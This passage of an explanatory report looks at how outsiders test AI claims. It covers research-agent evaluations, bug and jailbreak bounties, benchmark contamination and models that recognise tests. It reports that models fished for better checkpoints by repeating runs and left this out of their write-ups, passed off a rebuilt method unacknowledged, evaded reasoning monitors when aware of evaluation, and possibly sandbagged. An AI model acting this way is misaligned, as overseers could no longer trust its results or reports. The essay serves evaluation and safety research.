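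The rerun is better evidence, because the team gave the alarm question to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, with the same time and model credits. This agent did better in finding and using a real dataset, but its experiments were again too small and it contributed nothing new. It also managed its budget badly, this time in the opposite way, by spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days and leaving nearly 100 hours unused.

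By the earlier arithmetic, two failures on unrelated scaffolds count about twice as much as two on the same scaffold. These scaffolds were somewhat related, because the same team wrote nearly the same instructions for both. The team also spent less time refining the Codex version. The write-up describes the new paper's faults but doesn't score it out of six.

Agents' poor use of their budgets makes it harder to set fair rules for human help. On PostTrainBench, which tests how well agents train small language models, a person prompted GPT-5.5 to continue whenever it stopped early, according to a note on the leaderboard. The CRUX team gave its OpenClaw agents an extra day, which is included in the six days, and asked them to rewrite their papers more clearly. A proponent might have told the agents to throw out the failing idea and start again. The two sides need to decide before the run whether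 the agent or the proponent would then deserve the credit for the paper.

The team couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model at the time, Claude Fable 5, because Anthropic had limited its abilities in advanced AI research. Such a limit may be a sensible precaution, but it keeps outsiders from learning what the model could do without it. A developer that wants a skeptic's verdict on the underlying model has to provide a version without the limit. The team planned to test Fable 5 and other newer models, and Kapoor told *Nature* in August that such tests had begun. No results seem to have appeared by early December 2026.

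Lu and the CRUX team are partly arguing about different claims. Kirgis and colleagues deliberately used general-purpose scaffolds and didn't adapt them to a particular question, so their result applies to agents a researcher could set up without building a special system. Lu's objection concerns the best that current models can do with a scaffold made for research. The two sides could test that objection on a third unpublished paper. Lu would submit a scaffold in advance and get the same six days and $3,000, the CRUX team would run its own, and the paper's authors would grade both results without knowing which was which.

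### Evaluators who state their views

In the CRUX paper's section on the team's own biases, Kirgis and colleagues write that some core members are known for thinking imminent runaway self-improvement unlikely, and that this could have affected both the design and the interpretation. The team chose the papers, decided which passages in the agents' logs counted as failures, and chose how to describe those failures. The core team attributes them to a lack of creativity and judgment, while some co-authors think the agents reasoned badly or got stuck on an early idea.

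Readers can use this kind of disclosure to ask which decisions a prior view could have influenced. The page limit and the unspent credits don't depend on anyone's view of superintelligence, but the explanation "lack of creativity" might. A reader who expects rapid progress could reasonably accept the scores and reject that explanation. That would make more sense than discounting the whole study by some fixed amount because skeptics ran it.

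The team also recorded its collaborators' predictions before the runs. The median was a 30% chance that an agent's paper would get at least a weak accept. If the two papers' chances were independent, someone who believed this would have expected two rejections about half the time (0.7² = 0.49), so the result shouldn't have changed that person's mind much, though it should have made the one respondent who said 95% reconsider.

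The survey makes the team's reporting easier to trust, because some findings were better for the agents than the collaborators had expected. Nine of eleven predicted that an agent would get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't resolve, and seven expected it to select or manipulate results to make them look better. The team reported that the agents got past nearly every technical obstacle and showed no significant cheating of this kind. The team also published reviews, survey answers and logs, but had to withhold the logs and the agent's paper for the research that wasn't yet public.

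None of this replaces an opponent who can object while the test is being designed. The CRUX paper invites adversarial collaborations, and Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, say they would like adversarial collaborators on the core team. Such a person could insist on a different scaffold or paper before the agents start, when changes are much easier to make.

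### Tests that give the agent a score to improve

Other groups tested AI research ability in late 2026 with tasks of their own. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's InnovationEval, in which models had to invent a better method of post-training, the further training a language model gets after it has learned to predict text. The standard for success was SDPO, a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol hadn't seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips, no internet access, and a strong existing method to beat.

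On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. It also made training much slower, and it got part of its gain in ways that the task didn't allow. After Epoch AI corrected for both problems, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5's method achieved none of SDPO's improvement.

Both models nevertheless reported improvements. They had repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. CRUX, by contrast, had found that agents dropped attractive claims when the data didn't support them. The models and instructions were different, but an agent trying to raise a score also has more opportunity to cheat than one trying to persuade a reader, so whoever runs such a test has to check how the agent got its score.

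Epoch AI then tried GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO without acknowledging it, while Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several bad results. Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch AI gave it the paper. These models didn't need to invent anything and still couldn't match the original result, so the 15% can't be only a measure of inventiveness.

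Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, reached a much more favourable conclusion. They wanted to measure how well a model chooses experiments, separately from how well it writes code. The model under test describes an experiment in words, a fixed coding agent carries it out, and the model reads the results and decides what to try next. The eight tasks include choosing training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. Each run gets up to 40 hours of computing on one chip.

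The main measure is a ratio of computing time. If the best expert needs 40 hours to reach a score and the model reaches it in 20, the model is twice as efficient. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, and compared every model with the best human attempt. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An Opus 5.5 run cost $282 on average, and an expert's run cost $9,123.

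Human experts, like models, need suitable conditions to show what they can do. Jaffe and Sherburn paid the experts to read about their subject for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, but required them to work through the coding agent and didn't let them use AI to plan experiments. These restrictions might have held back experts who normally write their own code or plan with an AI model's help. However, the comparison also favours the humans, because it uses the best human attempt on each task but the average of the model's six attempts.

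Jaffe and Sherburn also checked whether dividing the work between two agents had held the models back. When Opus 4.8 did the same tasks alone and wrote its own code, its efficiency was 0.80 times the expert level instead of 0.84, a negligible difference. Making Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments seemed to help more. It became 1.38 times as efficient for 53% more money, but the interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so it may not have improved at all.

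Jaffe and Sherburn list the test's possible biases and say whether each would overstate or understate the models' ability, rather than describing their own views. For example, using tasks with quick, clean scores may overstate it, and Jaffe and Sherburn's limited work on elicitation may understate it. A skeptic can use such a list without knowing anything about the people who wrote it. But outsiders can't examine the eight tasks, which Jaffe and Sherburn keep secret so that developers can't train on them.

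### One model, two verdicts

| Test | What the agent got | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRUX's second test | A research question | The original authors' scores, out of six | 2 and 1 |
| InnovationEval | A method to improve, with fixed measures | Share of SDPO's improvement | 15% at best for models that hadn't seen it |
| TasteVal | A defined problem and a score after each experiment | Computing needed to match the best expert | 2.3 times as efficient |

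The table compares different models, so part of the contrast could be ordinary progress. But Jaffe and Sherburn also tested Opus 4.8, the model behind both rejected CRUX papers. Its efficiency was 0.84, with an interval from 0.45 to 1.78, so they couldn't distinguish it from the best human attempts. The same model can therefore look like a leading expert on one group's tasks and get a strong reject on another's, even if both groups ran it honestly.

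The most obvious difference is the score after each experiment. To test its effect, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and the validation data on four tasks. Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the expert level, and the older Opus 4.5's fell by a similar proportion. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The experts had been able to see their scores, so 0.54 probably understates the model's relative efficiency. Still, this is better evidence about the effect of the task than a comparison between studies, because the model and the people running it stayed the same.

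Even within TasteVal, a skeptic and a proponent could choose different headline figures. The best models' results have doubled every three months since December 2025 when measured by computing efficiency. They have doubled only every 14.6 months since 2023, with no sign of acceleration, when measured by the final score relative to the expert's.

None of 540 submissions from the models contained a truly new component, but neither did any of the experts' submissions. The tasks evidently didn't require that kind of invention, so a skeptic can't use its absence to show that models are worse at it than people. An AI model, Fable 5.0, classified the submissions, which adds some doubt about these results. Ai2's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* warns that small changes to the set-up can produce very different verdicts on novelty.

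All three tests gave the agent its problem. Hall and Myers (2026) suggest in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* that choosing a problem may be harder. They found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. Andy Hall, a CRUX collaborator, had not expected AI to fail. He had written in January that it was coming for his field "like a freight train".

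*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also found that models did much worse than people. But it scored research proposals by their similarity to what researchers published the following year, so an excellent idea that nobody else had would score badly.

Epoch AI itself has published both kinds of verdict. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), published in the same month as InnovationEval, reported that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra earned 65% of the marks on tasks from the organisation's own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. AI had failed every task in a smaller trial in February.

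The right task depends on how AI companies make progress. TasteVal is closer to the work that matters if they mostly improve measurable scores, and CRUX is closer if they need people to notice that a whole approach has failed. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work is of each kind. A skeptic and a proponent who disagree about this could run the same agent on three versions of one research problem. The agent would get a score after every experiment in the first version, only the data in the second, and only the question in the third. Each side would predict beforehand at which version the agent would start to fail.

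## Paying outsiders to find failures

A developer can set up a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders for each valid failure they report. People who think they can find one can then come forward, so the developer doesn't have to pick its skeptics one at a time. Software companies mostly use bounties to find security flaws, and AI developers have begun using them to test claims about their models' safeguards.

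The company first publishes a scope, meaning the products and kinds of failure it will pay for, and a table of rewards that rise with severity. A bounty on the bookkeeping agent might offer $5,000 for a failure that sends money to the wrong account and $100 for one that misfiles a receipt. Reviewers then triage the reports, checking whether each failure is real, how serious it is, and whether someone has already reported it. Usually only the first valid report of a flaw earns a reward. The last step is disclosure, in which the finder publishes the details, normally after giving the company time to fix the flaw.

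*Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's bug bounty program, which paid 632 people from 68 countries in 2023. Most reports don't lead to a bug. Google's published rewards are maximums, and its own reviewers decide the actual sums. The company that built the product therefore also writes the rules, judges the reports and pays the rewards. Platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd, which run bounties for other companies, help settle disputes, but a bounty hunter still has less protection than a skeptic who has agreed on an arbiter beforehand.

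### When a search is worth the time

Someone motivated only by money will look for failures if the chance of finding one times the reward is greater than the cost of searching. A 2% chance at $25,000 is worth $500, so they won't spend $2,000 worth of time on it. If everyone makes the same calculation, the company will get no reports whether or not its product is sound, so a lack of reports is weak evidence that it is.

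Competition makes the offer worth even less to each hunter. If 50 hunters each have an independent 2% chance of succeeding and the company pays only the first to succeed, there is a 64% chance that somebody wins, but the average hunter's expected payout is only about $320.

A fixed reward also attracts less searching as the product improves. If a hunter's time is worth $100 an hour, a $25,000 reward covers 250 hours, so searching is worthwhile as long as a flaw takes less than 250 hours to find on average. A flaw might take 50 hours to find at first, then 200, then 400, as the company fixes the ones that hunters report. By the time it takes 400 hours, the hunters have left, although the product still has flaws. If nobody reports a flaw for a long time, this suggests at best that finding one takes more than about 250 hours. To support a claim that it takes 1,000 hours, the company would have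 to offer about $100,000.

*Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (2024) models a race between honest hunters and criminals to find the same flaws. In the model, a company that only wants to fix its flaws does best by lowering its bounty as serious flaws become less likely. It has less to gain from a search that will probably find nothing. But if the company wants to convince other people that its product has no serious flaws, it has to raise the reward as the product gets better.

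In the same model, the company can also reward people with recognition, such as public credit or a place on a leaderboard. Each extra dollar's worth of recognition lets it cut the cash reward for a severe flaw by 50 cents.

### What software companies got for their money

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) found that the bounty programmes for Chrome and Firefox compared well with the cost of employing full-time researchers. Over three years, Chrome's programme cost about $580,000 for 501 flaws and Firefox's about $570,000 for 190, or roughly $1,200 and $3,000 per flaw. Bounty hunters found 28% of the patched flaws in Chrome's security advisories and 24% of those in Firefox's.

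The hunters did less well. Among those who earned any rewards, the most common number was one, and the work typically paid less than a full-time job.

Outsiders also find flaws fastest soon after a programme launches. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne and found that the rate of discovery fell roughly as 1/t^0.4, where t is the time since launch. After ten weeks, a programme would get about 40% as many finds per week as in the first. Later finds earned more on average, but not enough to make up for the growing difficulty of finding them for a hunter who stayed with one programme. That hunter's expected payoff changed roughly as k^−0.45, where k is the number of flaws they had found in the programme, so by the tenth find it was down by about 65%. For hunters who spread their work over many programmes,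 the expected payoff rose slowly, as k^0.19.

Hunters therefore have good reason to move on. In the simplest version of Maillart and colleagues' analysis, each new programme launched in a month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing one. A bounty on last year's AI model could stop drawing reports because a newer model has a bounty too. Maillart and colleagues advise companies to recruit new hunters instead of trying to keep the old ones, since each person brings different skills and soon runs out of flaws those skills can reveal.

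A company can also offer larger rewards. In July 2024, Google raised the top reward in its main programme from $31,337 to $101,010, and Wang and colleagues compared the next six months with the 18 months before. The monthly number of bugs rose by 37%, to about 48, although they couldn't show that the higher rewards had caused the overall increase. The evidence was stronger for bugs in the most sensitive products, where rewards had risen most. The number of bugs didn't rise significantly in Google's programmes with unchanged rewards.

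Economists measure this kind of response by elasticity, the percentage change in quantity divided by the percentage change in price.

| Kind of bug | Bugs per month, before and after | Average reward, before and after | Elasticity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High or critical severity | 9.9 and 15.3 | $2,292 and $7,558 | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.58) |
| Exceptionally good report | 1.5 and 4.7 | $5,064 and $13,017 | 1.34 (0.36 to 5.39) |

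For bugs in the most sensitive products, the elasticity was 7.24, but this estimate is very imprecise, with an interval from 2.20 to 32.44. Google attracted no more newcomers than before, but it did attract a few very productive ones. Experienced hunters also found more of the most valuable bugs.

These results help explain an earlier study of HackerOne data, in which Sridhar and Ng (2021) found that the supply of reports responded only weakly to rewards. They concluded that hunters mostly have other motives. Many hunters may report bugs they happened to come across, and a higher reward won't make them come across more. Professionals can choose which product to spend the next month on, so a higher reward can attract them. A developer that wants a severe test needs the professionals, so it shouldn't judge a bounty by the total number of reports.

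### Reports that cost almost nothing to write

AI tools have made it cheaper to search for flaws, which should help companies whose rewards are too low, but they have also made it cheaper to report flaws that don't exist. If a chatbot can produce a plausible report for a few cents, submitting it is worthwhile even with a 0.1% chance of a $2,000 reward, because that chance is worth $2. The company then has to read about 1,000 reports to find a valid one. At half an hour each, that takes 500 hours.

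Oyama, Kamba and Ota (2026), in *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era*, describe the resulting flood. Bugcrowd reported that its queue had grown by 334% in three weeks. In January 2026 the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended their bounty after a wave of AI-generated reports. Other programmes made it harder to take part:

- Cantina makes hunters pay a deposit with each report, which it keeps if the report is spam and refunds if a rejected report was in good faith.
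- Immunefi limits newcomers to one report a day until one of their reports has earned money.
- Code4rena sets stricter limits for people with a poor record of valid reports.
- GitHub requires a working demonstration of each bug.
- The Node.js programme on HackerOne blocks new hunters who have no record at all.

A deposit works because it costs a careless hunter much more than a careful one. With a $20 deposit, someone whose reports are valid once in 1,000 times would lose almost $20 per report, on average, to win $2. Someone who is right half the time would lose at most $10 per report on average, and usually less because of the refunds. Appel's refundable charge for election recounts works similarly.

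Reputation is easier to use, but it shuts out newcomers, which is a serious drawback if Maillart and colleagues are right about the value of new people. Some of the productive hunters Google attracted in 2024 had no record in its programmes. Demanding proof can also go wrong. The security company GitGuardian reported leaked private keys and was paid nothing for some of them, because reviewers wanted a demonstration that would have amounted to an attack.

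Oyama and colleagues built on the model in *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* to work out when such rules are worthwhile. The rules discourage honest experts but not criminals, who never submit reports. In the main example, stricter rules shrink the pool of experts from about 26 to 9. If reading reports costs the company nothing, its total costs from attacks and bounties rise by 9%, because criminals reach more flaws first. The rules start to save the company money only when reading reports makes up about an eighth of its costs. For companies with the most to lose from an attack, the burden of reports must be even heavier before the rules help.

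These results come from a model with invented units, so the eighth isn't a rule of thumb. The model also assumes the company keeps its bounty fixed. With the same numbers, a company that continually adjusts its bounty never gains from the rules, because it can lower the bounty itself if it wants fewer reports.

### Proving that OLMo's documentation was wrong

In August 2024, a bounty at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas, offered participants money for finding failures in OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, together with WildGuard, a filter for harmful requests and answers. The organisers asked for stronger evidence than a single strange answer. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that 495 people took part over two days, filed 200 reports, and won $7,400 of the $10,000 on offer.

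The organisers wrote a model card, a document describing the model's purpose and performance, and deliberately made its claims too ambitious. Participants had to show that the model violated the card in a way that mattered, and give enough evidence to establish that the failure was systematic. Suppose the card's claim is that a filter stops 95% of a certain kind of request. If ten out of a fair sample of 50 get through, the claim is almost certainly wrong, because a filter that good would let through ten or more in fewer than one in 1,000 such samples.

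The software recorded every prompt and answer, so nobody could run 500 requests and pretend to have run only the worst 50. The panel of judges checked some of the reports and found several whose arguments didn't match their data.

The judges came from the Allen Institute and its safety partner, UL Research Institutes, so they were ruling on their own documentation. Volunteers took the participants' side in discussions and helped them improve their reports. The judges treated each report as a small scientific paper and sent most back at the first stage. The most common reason was that the participant had found another example of a known problem instead of a systematic flaw.

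The panel initially paid only for systematic failures, at $500 each. This frustrated people used to ordinary security bounties, where one working attack is enough. During the first day, the panel added a $50 reward for interesting single examples. It stopped paying that reward for jailbreaks, which get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, at the end of that day because participants could mass-produce them.

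One security engineer complained about both decisions but kept going, and won two $500 rewards, a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work, and $350 more. McGregor and colleagues think he would have given up without the small payments. They recommend paying something for a limited number of single examples.

Another participant, a policy researcher, noticed that the card could be read as supporting legal advice and showed that OLMo readily gave such advice, sometimes with invented details. The panel changed the card to exclude legal advice, which made the claim more accurate but did not change the model's behavior. This was reasonable for a test of documentation, but when a developer says it has dealt with a hunter's report, it helps to know whether it changed the model or only the documentation.

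While reading reports, the panel also discovered that the organisers had connected the filter to the model more permissively than expected. Some of the failures therefore came from the set-up and might not have occurred with stricter settings. Nobody had told the participants how the filter and the model were connected, so they couldn't have known which one they were testing.

### Bounties on safeguards

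Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly offered money for universal jailbreaks, a much rarer kind of failure in which a single technique gets a model to answer a range of forbidden questions. Jailbreaks that work on only one question are common, but they may not help an attacker much. Anthropic gave participants ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could get detailed answers to all of them from a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with new filters called constitutional classifiers. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that none of them found a universal jailbreak.

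If one person had won the whole $15,000, the group would have averaged about $5 an hour. Most participants must have been curious, keen to make a name for themselves, or too optimistic about their chances. The rule that nobody will search for less than their time is worth is therefore too strict. Publishing the hours saves readers from guessing how much searching the reward bought.

By the rule of three, no finds in 3,000 hours suggests a rate below about one find per 1,000 hours. But this assumes that every hour is equally likely to produce a find. The participants averaged only about 16 hours each, which shows little about what one of them could do in 1,000 hours.

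In February 2025, Anthropic opened a demo version with eight levels to the public. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports more than 300,000 chats from 339 participants. Four teams passed all the levels and shared $55,000. One used a universal jailbreak, one used a borderline case, and two used several separate jailbreaks. The earlier test found no universal jailbreak, but that didn't prove one was practically impossible. The two results don't contradict each other, because the tests used different versions and different questions. Anthropic then announced another bounty on an updated version of the filters, with rewards of up to $25,000.

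| Test | Task | Top reward | Reported effort | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first test of the filters | Ten questions | $15,000 | 183 people, over 3,000 hours | None |
| Anthropic's public challenge, February 2025 | Eight levels | $55,000 paid in total | 339 people, over 300,000 chats | One, and one borderline |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 bounty, September 2025 | Ten questions | $25,000 | — | — |
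| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty, from April 2026 | Five questions | $25,000, later $50,000 | — | — |
| Anthropic's test of Claude Fable 5, by June 2026 | — | — | Over 1,000 hours | None |
| OpenAI's continuing programme, from July 2026 | A fixed biosafety challenge | $50,000 | — | — |

OpenAI has offered bounties for jailbreaks that concern biological and, at first, chemical dangers. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak to get through all ten questions and $10,000 to the first team to get through them with several jailbreaks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the number of questions to five, which made the prize considerably easier to win. A technique with an independent 80% chance of working on each question has an 11% chance of getting through ten and a 33% chance of getting through five. A find in 2026 therefore wouldn't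 show that OpenAI's safeguards had got worse since 2025. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published how many people took part in its bounties, how long they searched, or what they found.

In July 2026, OpenAI turned the bounty into a continuing private programme, covering GPT-5.6 and later models, and raised the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. Someone who expects to spend time worth $2,000 now needs a 4% chance of success to break even, down from 8%, so the hunter with a 2% chance still has no financial reason to try. Hunters must apply and, if accepted, sign a non-disclosure agreement. Secrecy is sensible for a technique that might help someone make a biological weapon, but OpenAI could publish the number of participants, hours and valid finds without revealing any technique.

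### A clean bounty and a bypass three days after launch

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. SecurityWeek reported that external bounty hunters had found no universal jailbreaks in more than 1,000 hours. Hunters had spent about three times as long on the first test of the filters, so the new result was weaker evidence unless the hunters were better this time or had better tools.

By June 12, the US government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way to bypass some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. It imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended access to the model for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass was minor because weaker models, including some already widely available, could do the same things. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, and the government lifted the controls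 on June 30. At that point, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

The clean result was accurate within its scope, since the Amazon researchers' method wasn't a universal jailbreak either. But people outside the company cared about a failure that the result didn't cover. A developer and a skeptic should consider this when they agree on the scope, because someone who hasn't read the terms can take "no universal jailbreaks" to mean "no way past the safeguards."

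Anthropic and several partners have since started work on a common severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, and Anthropic opened a HackerOne programme for reporting them. In Anthropic's published draft, a jailbreak gets points for how far it takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. The total gives a level from 0 to 4. Judges can raise the level if they think the formula underestimates the danger, but they can't lower it.

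If a jailbreak gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools, it rates 0 on the scale, whatever its other scores. By Anthropic's account, what the Amazon researchers found would probably rate at or near 0. A jailbreak's rating can also fall without any change to the model, because other tools have caught up. That is fair as a measure of danger, but a hunter who spends three months on a jailbreak can't know what it will be worth at the end. The scale would also be more convincing if someone other than the developer applied it.

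### Planting flaws to test the hunters

Hours are a crude measure of search effort. OpenAI reports spending more than 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, but readers can't tell from that figure how good the search is at finding them.

A better check is to plant flaws and see how many the hunters find. Airports test security screeners in a similar way, by adding pictures of weapons to the X-ray images of real bags. An arbiter could give hunters a copy of the bookkeeping agent with ten hidden faults, such as one that makes it round up invoices from a certain supplier. To test a safeguard, the arbiter could forbid a list of harmless subjects and secretly leave gaps in the filter for a few of them. If the hunters find nine of the ten planted flaws and no real ones, that is good evidence that the system has few real flaws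 of that kind. Finding no real flaws is very weak evidence if the hunters also missed all the planted ones.

Planted flaws also give a rough estimate of how many real ones remain. Hunters who find six out of ten planted flaws seem to catch about 60% of real flaws too. If they also find 12 real flaws, the product probably has about 20 in total (12/0.6). With so few planted flaws, though, the catch rate could be from about 31% to 83%, which would put the total between 14 and 38.

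The estimate will be too low if the planted flaws are easier to find than the real ones, and they probably will be. The developer can only plant flaws that someone has thought of, and the most worrying real flaws are those nobody at the company thought of. A skeptic could plant the flaws instead, and would at least have different blind spots from the developer.

The company has to pay for planted flaws as if they were real, or hunters will feel cheated. This also keeps the search worthwhile when the product is very good. A hunter with a 40% chance of finding a planted flaw that pays $5,000 can expect $2,000 even if there are no real flaws. The hunters need to know that planted flaws exist, but not which flaws are planted.

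### Estimating what nobody has found

Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back, and counting how many in the next catch have marks. This method, called capture-recapture, also works for estimating the number of flaws, without anyone having to plant flaws first.

Suppose two teams search the same model separately. One finds 12 flaws and the other finds 10, with 6 in common. The second team found half of the flaws that the first team found, so it probably found about half of all the flaws, which would make the total about 20. The general formula for this estimate is n₁n₂/m, where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of flaws each team found and m is the number both found. Together the teams found 16 different flaws (12 + 10 − 6), so about four remain. The estimate is imprecise because the numbers are small, and a rough 95% interval for the total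 runs from the 16 already found to 25.

The formula assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find and that one team's finds don't depend on the other's, but neither assumption is likely to be true. Imagine a model with 40 flaws, of which ten are so obvious that every team finds them and each team has a 10% chance of finding each of the other 30. Both teams find 13 on average and have 10.3 in common, so the estimate is about 16 instead of 40. The estimate also excludes flaws that neither team could find, such as a weakness in Swahili when both teams test the model only in English.

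Shared blind spots make the estimate too low, so it is safer to treat it as a minimum. Using teams with different skills and languages reduces this problem. But if the teams deliberately divide the work, so that one checks only invoices and the other only payroll, they will find few of the same failures and the estimate will be far too high.

The count also depends on what the two teams agree to call one flaw. Google treats reports as duplicates if they come from the same underlying problem, which engineers can often trace to a particular piece of code. With a language model, an arbiter may have to guess whether two odd requests exploit one weakness or two. If the arbiter counts each slightly different request as a new flaw, the teams' findings will appear to overlap less, and the estimate will rise.

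Ordinary bounties pay nothing for duplicates, so a hunter who suspects that someone else has already reported a flaw won't bother to write it up. They therefore lose much of the information this method needs, because duplicates are the best sign that hunters are running out of flaws they can find. Oyama and colleagues cite a study which found that more hunters joined bounties during the COVID-19 pandemic and that duplicate reports rose disproportionately. A developer could pay perhaps a fifth of the reward for a duplicate, but would have to watch for friends who share their finds to collect twice.

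### Why none of this gives a failure rate

Even a perfect count of flaws wouldn't show how often a model fails, because people run into some flaws much more often than others. Twenty flaws that each spoil one bookkeeping task in 100,000 would together spoil about one in 5,000. The weakness with credit notes in the earlier example would spoil three in 100.

Dividing the number of successes by the number of attempts doesn't give a safeguard's failure rate either. Anthropic's public challenge had one successful team for every 85 participants, or one for every 75,000 chats. Participants chose what to try, so one chat might have been an idle question and another the last step of a week's work.

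A developer can measure a rate by fixing a set of attempts in advance. Anthropic tested the first version of its filters on 10,000 artificially generated jailbreak prompts and reports that the filters cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Those figures apply to the kinds of prompts Anthropic generated, while bounty hunters try to find other kinds. For the bookkeeping agent, the developer could count how often each flaw that hunters report appears in a random sample of customers' tasks, to see how much it matters.

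## Preventing advance preparation and selective reporting

Fixing the attempts in advance makes it possible to measure a rate, but it also lets the developer prepare for them. This can happen by accident, because companies train models on enormous amounts of text from the web, where people post test questions and answers. Researchers call it contamination when a model's training data contain test items or their answers. If the bookkeeping agent has memorised half the tasks in a test and completes 80% of the tasks it hasn't seen, it will score 90%, the rate its developer claims.

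New test items of the same kind can expose advance preparation. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote roughly 1,200 school arithmetic problems to match GSM8K, a popular public test. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, though the leading models did about as well on them as on GSM8K.

A developer can also train on imitations of the test items without using the items themselves. If a test consists of accounts from 100 bakeries, the developer can generate accounts for 50,000 invented bakeries and train on those. That is ordinary training if the agent will work for bakeries, but it makes the score misleading if the bakeries are meant to represent all small firms. Marcus made a similar objection to the 2022 image prompts. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that models may overfit to the formats and subjects popular on a public leaderboard.

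### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had scored about 25% on FrontierMath, a benchmark on which earlier models had scored about 2%. Around the same time, Epoch AI disclosed that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Epoch's contract had prevented it from disclosing this earlier, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known. OpenAI also had most of the problems and solutions, and had agreed only verbally not to train on them.

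Epoch AI admitted that it should have been more open about OpenAI's role, which it now describes on the benchmark's own pages. It also set aside 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not get. A held-out set lets people compare a model's scores on problems with and without solutions available to its developer. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on 43 problems, which means it missed about one. It must therefore have solved nearly all the problems outside OpenAI's subset, which leaves little room for a gap between the two scores.

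A developer can use solutions to decide which version of a model to release, even without training on them. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) also points out that FrontierMath's answers are numbers or formulas that a program can check, which makes such problems convenient for training.

### Ten private versions and one public score

Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models, and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that the site let a few preferred companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the one they chose. Meta, Google and Amazon were among the companies that benefited most.

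In the paper's simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. On the site's scale, a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of contests against the lower-rated model.

Some of that gain could be real, since users get a better model if the ten versions differ in quality and the company releases the best one. But the researchers also entered their own models on the live site and found that submitting several identical versions still gave an advantage. That advantage came entirely from luck, and the site could remove it by rating the winner again using only new votes.

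### Models that notice the test

A model can also spoil a test by recognising it. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when it was being tested. It told its testers, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening."

A model's ability to recognise tests matters most when the tests measure conduct. In the earlier example, a bad model failed 20% of a skilled skeptic's items and a good one failed 2%, so the good model was about 58 times as likely to pass all 20 items. Suppose the bad model recognises nine out of ten items as tests and behaves well on those. Its failure rate then drops to 2%, the same as the good model's, so passing all 20 items is no evidence that a model is good.

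Apollo Research, an independent evaluator that tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, reached much the same conclusion about its own results. Astra mentioned being evaluated much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol had. According to Transformer, an AI policy publication, Apollo said that low rates of misbehavior therefore "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment". A few days after the launch, OpenAI added a note to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) saying that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

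The next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was harder to test than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), summarized in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports that it showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. A model may notice a test without mentioning it, so counting mentions gives only a minimum for how often it notices.

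A related problem is that a model could recognise a test for dangerous abilities and underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on some of the biology tests. Mowshowitz mentions sandbagging as a worry, though such a small drop could easily have another cause.

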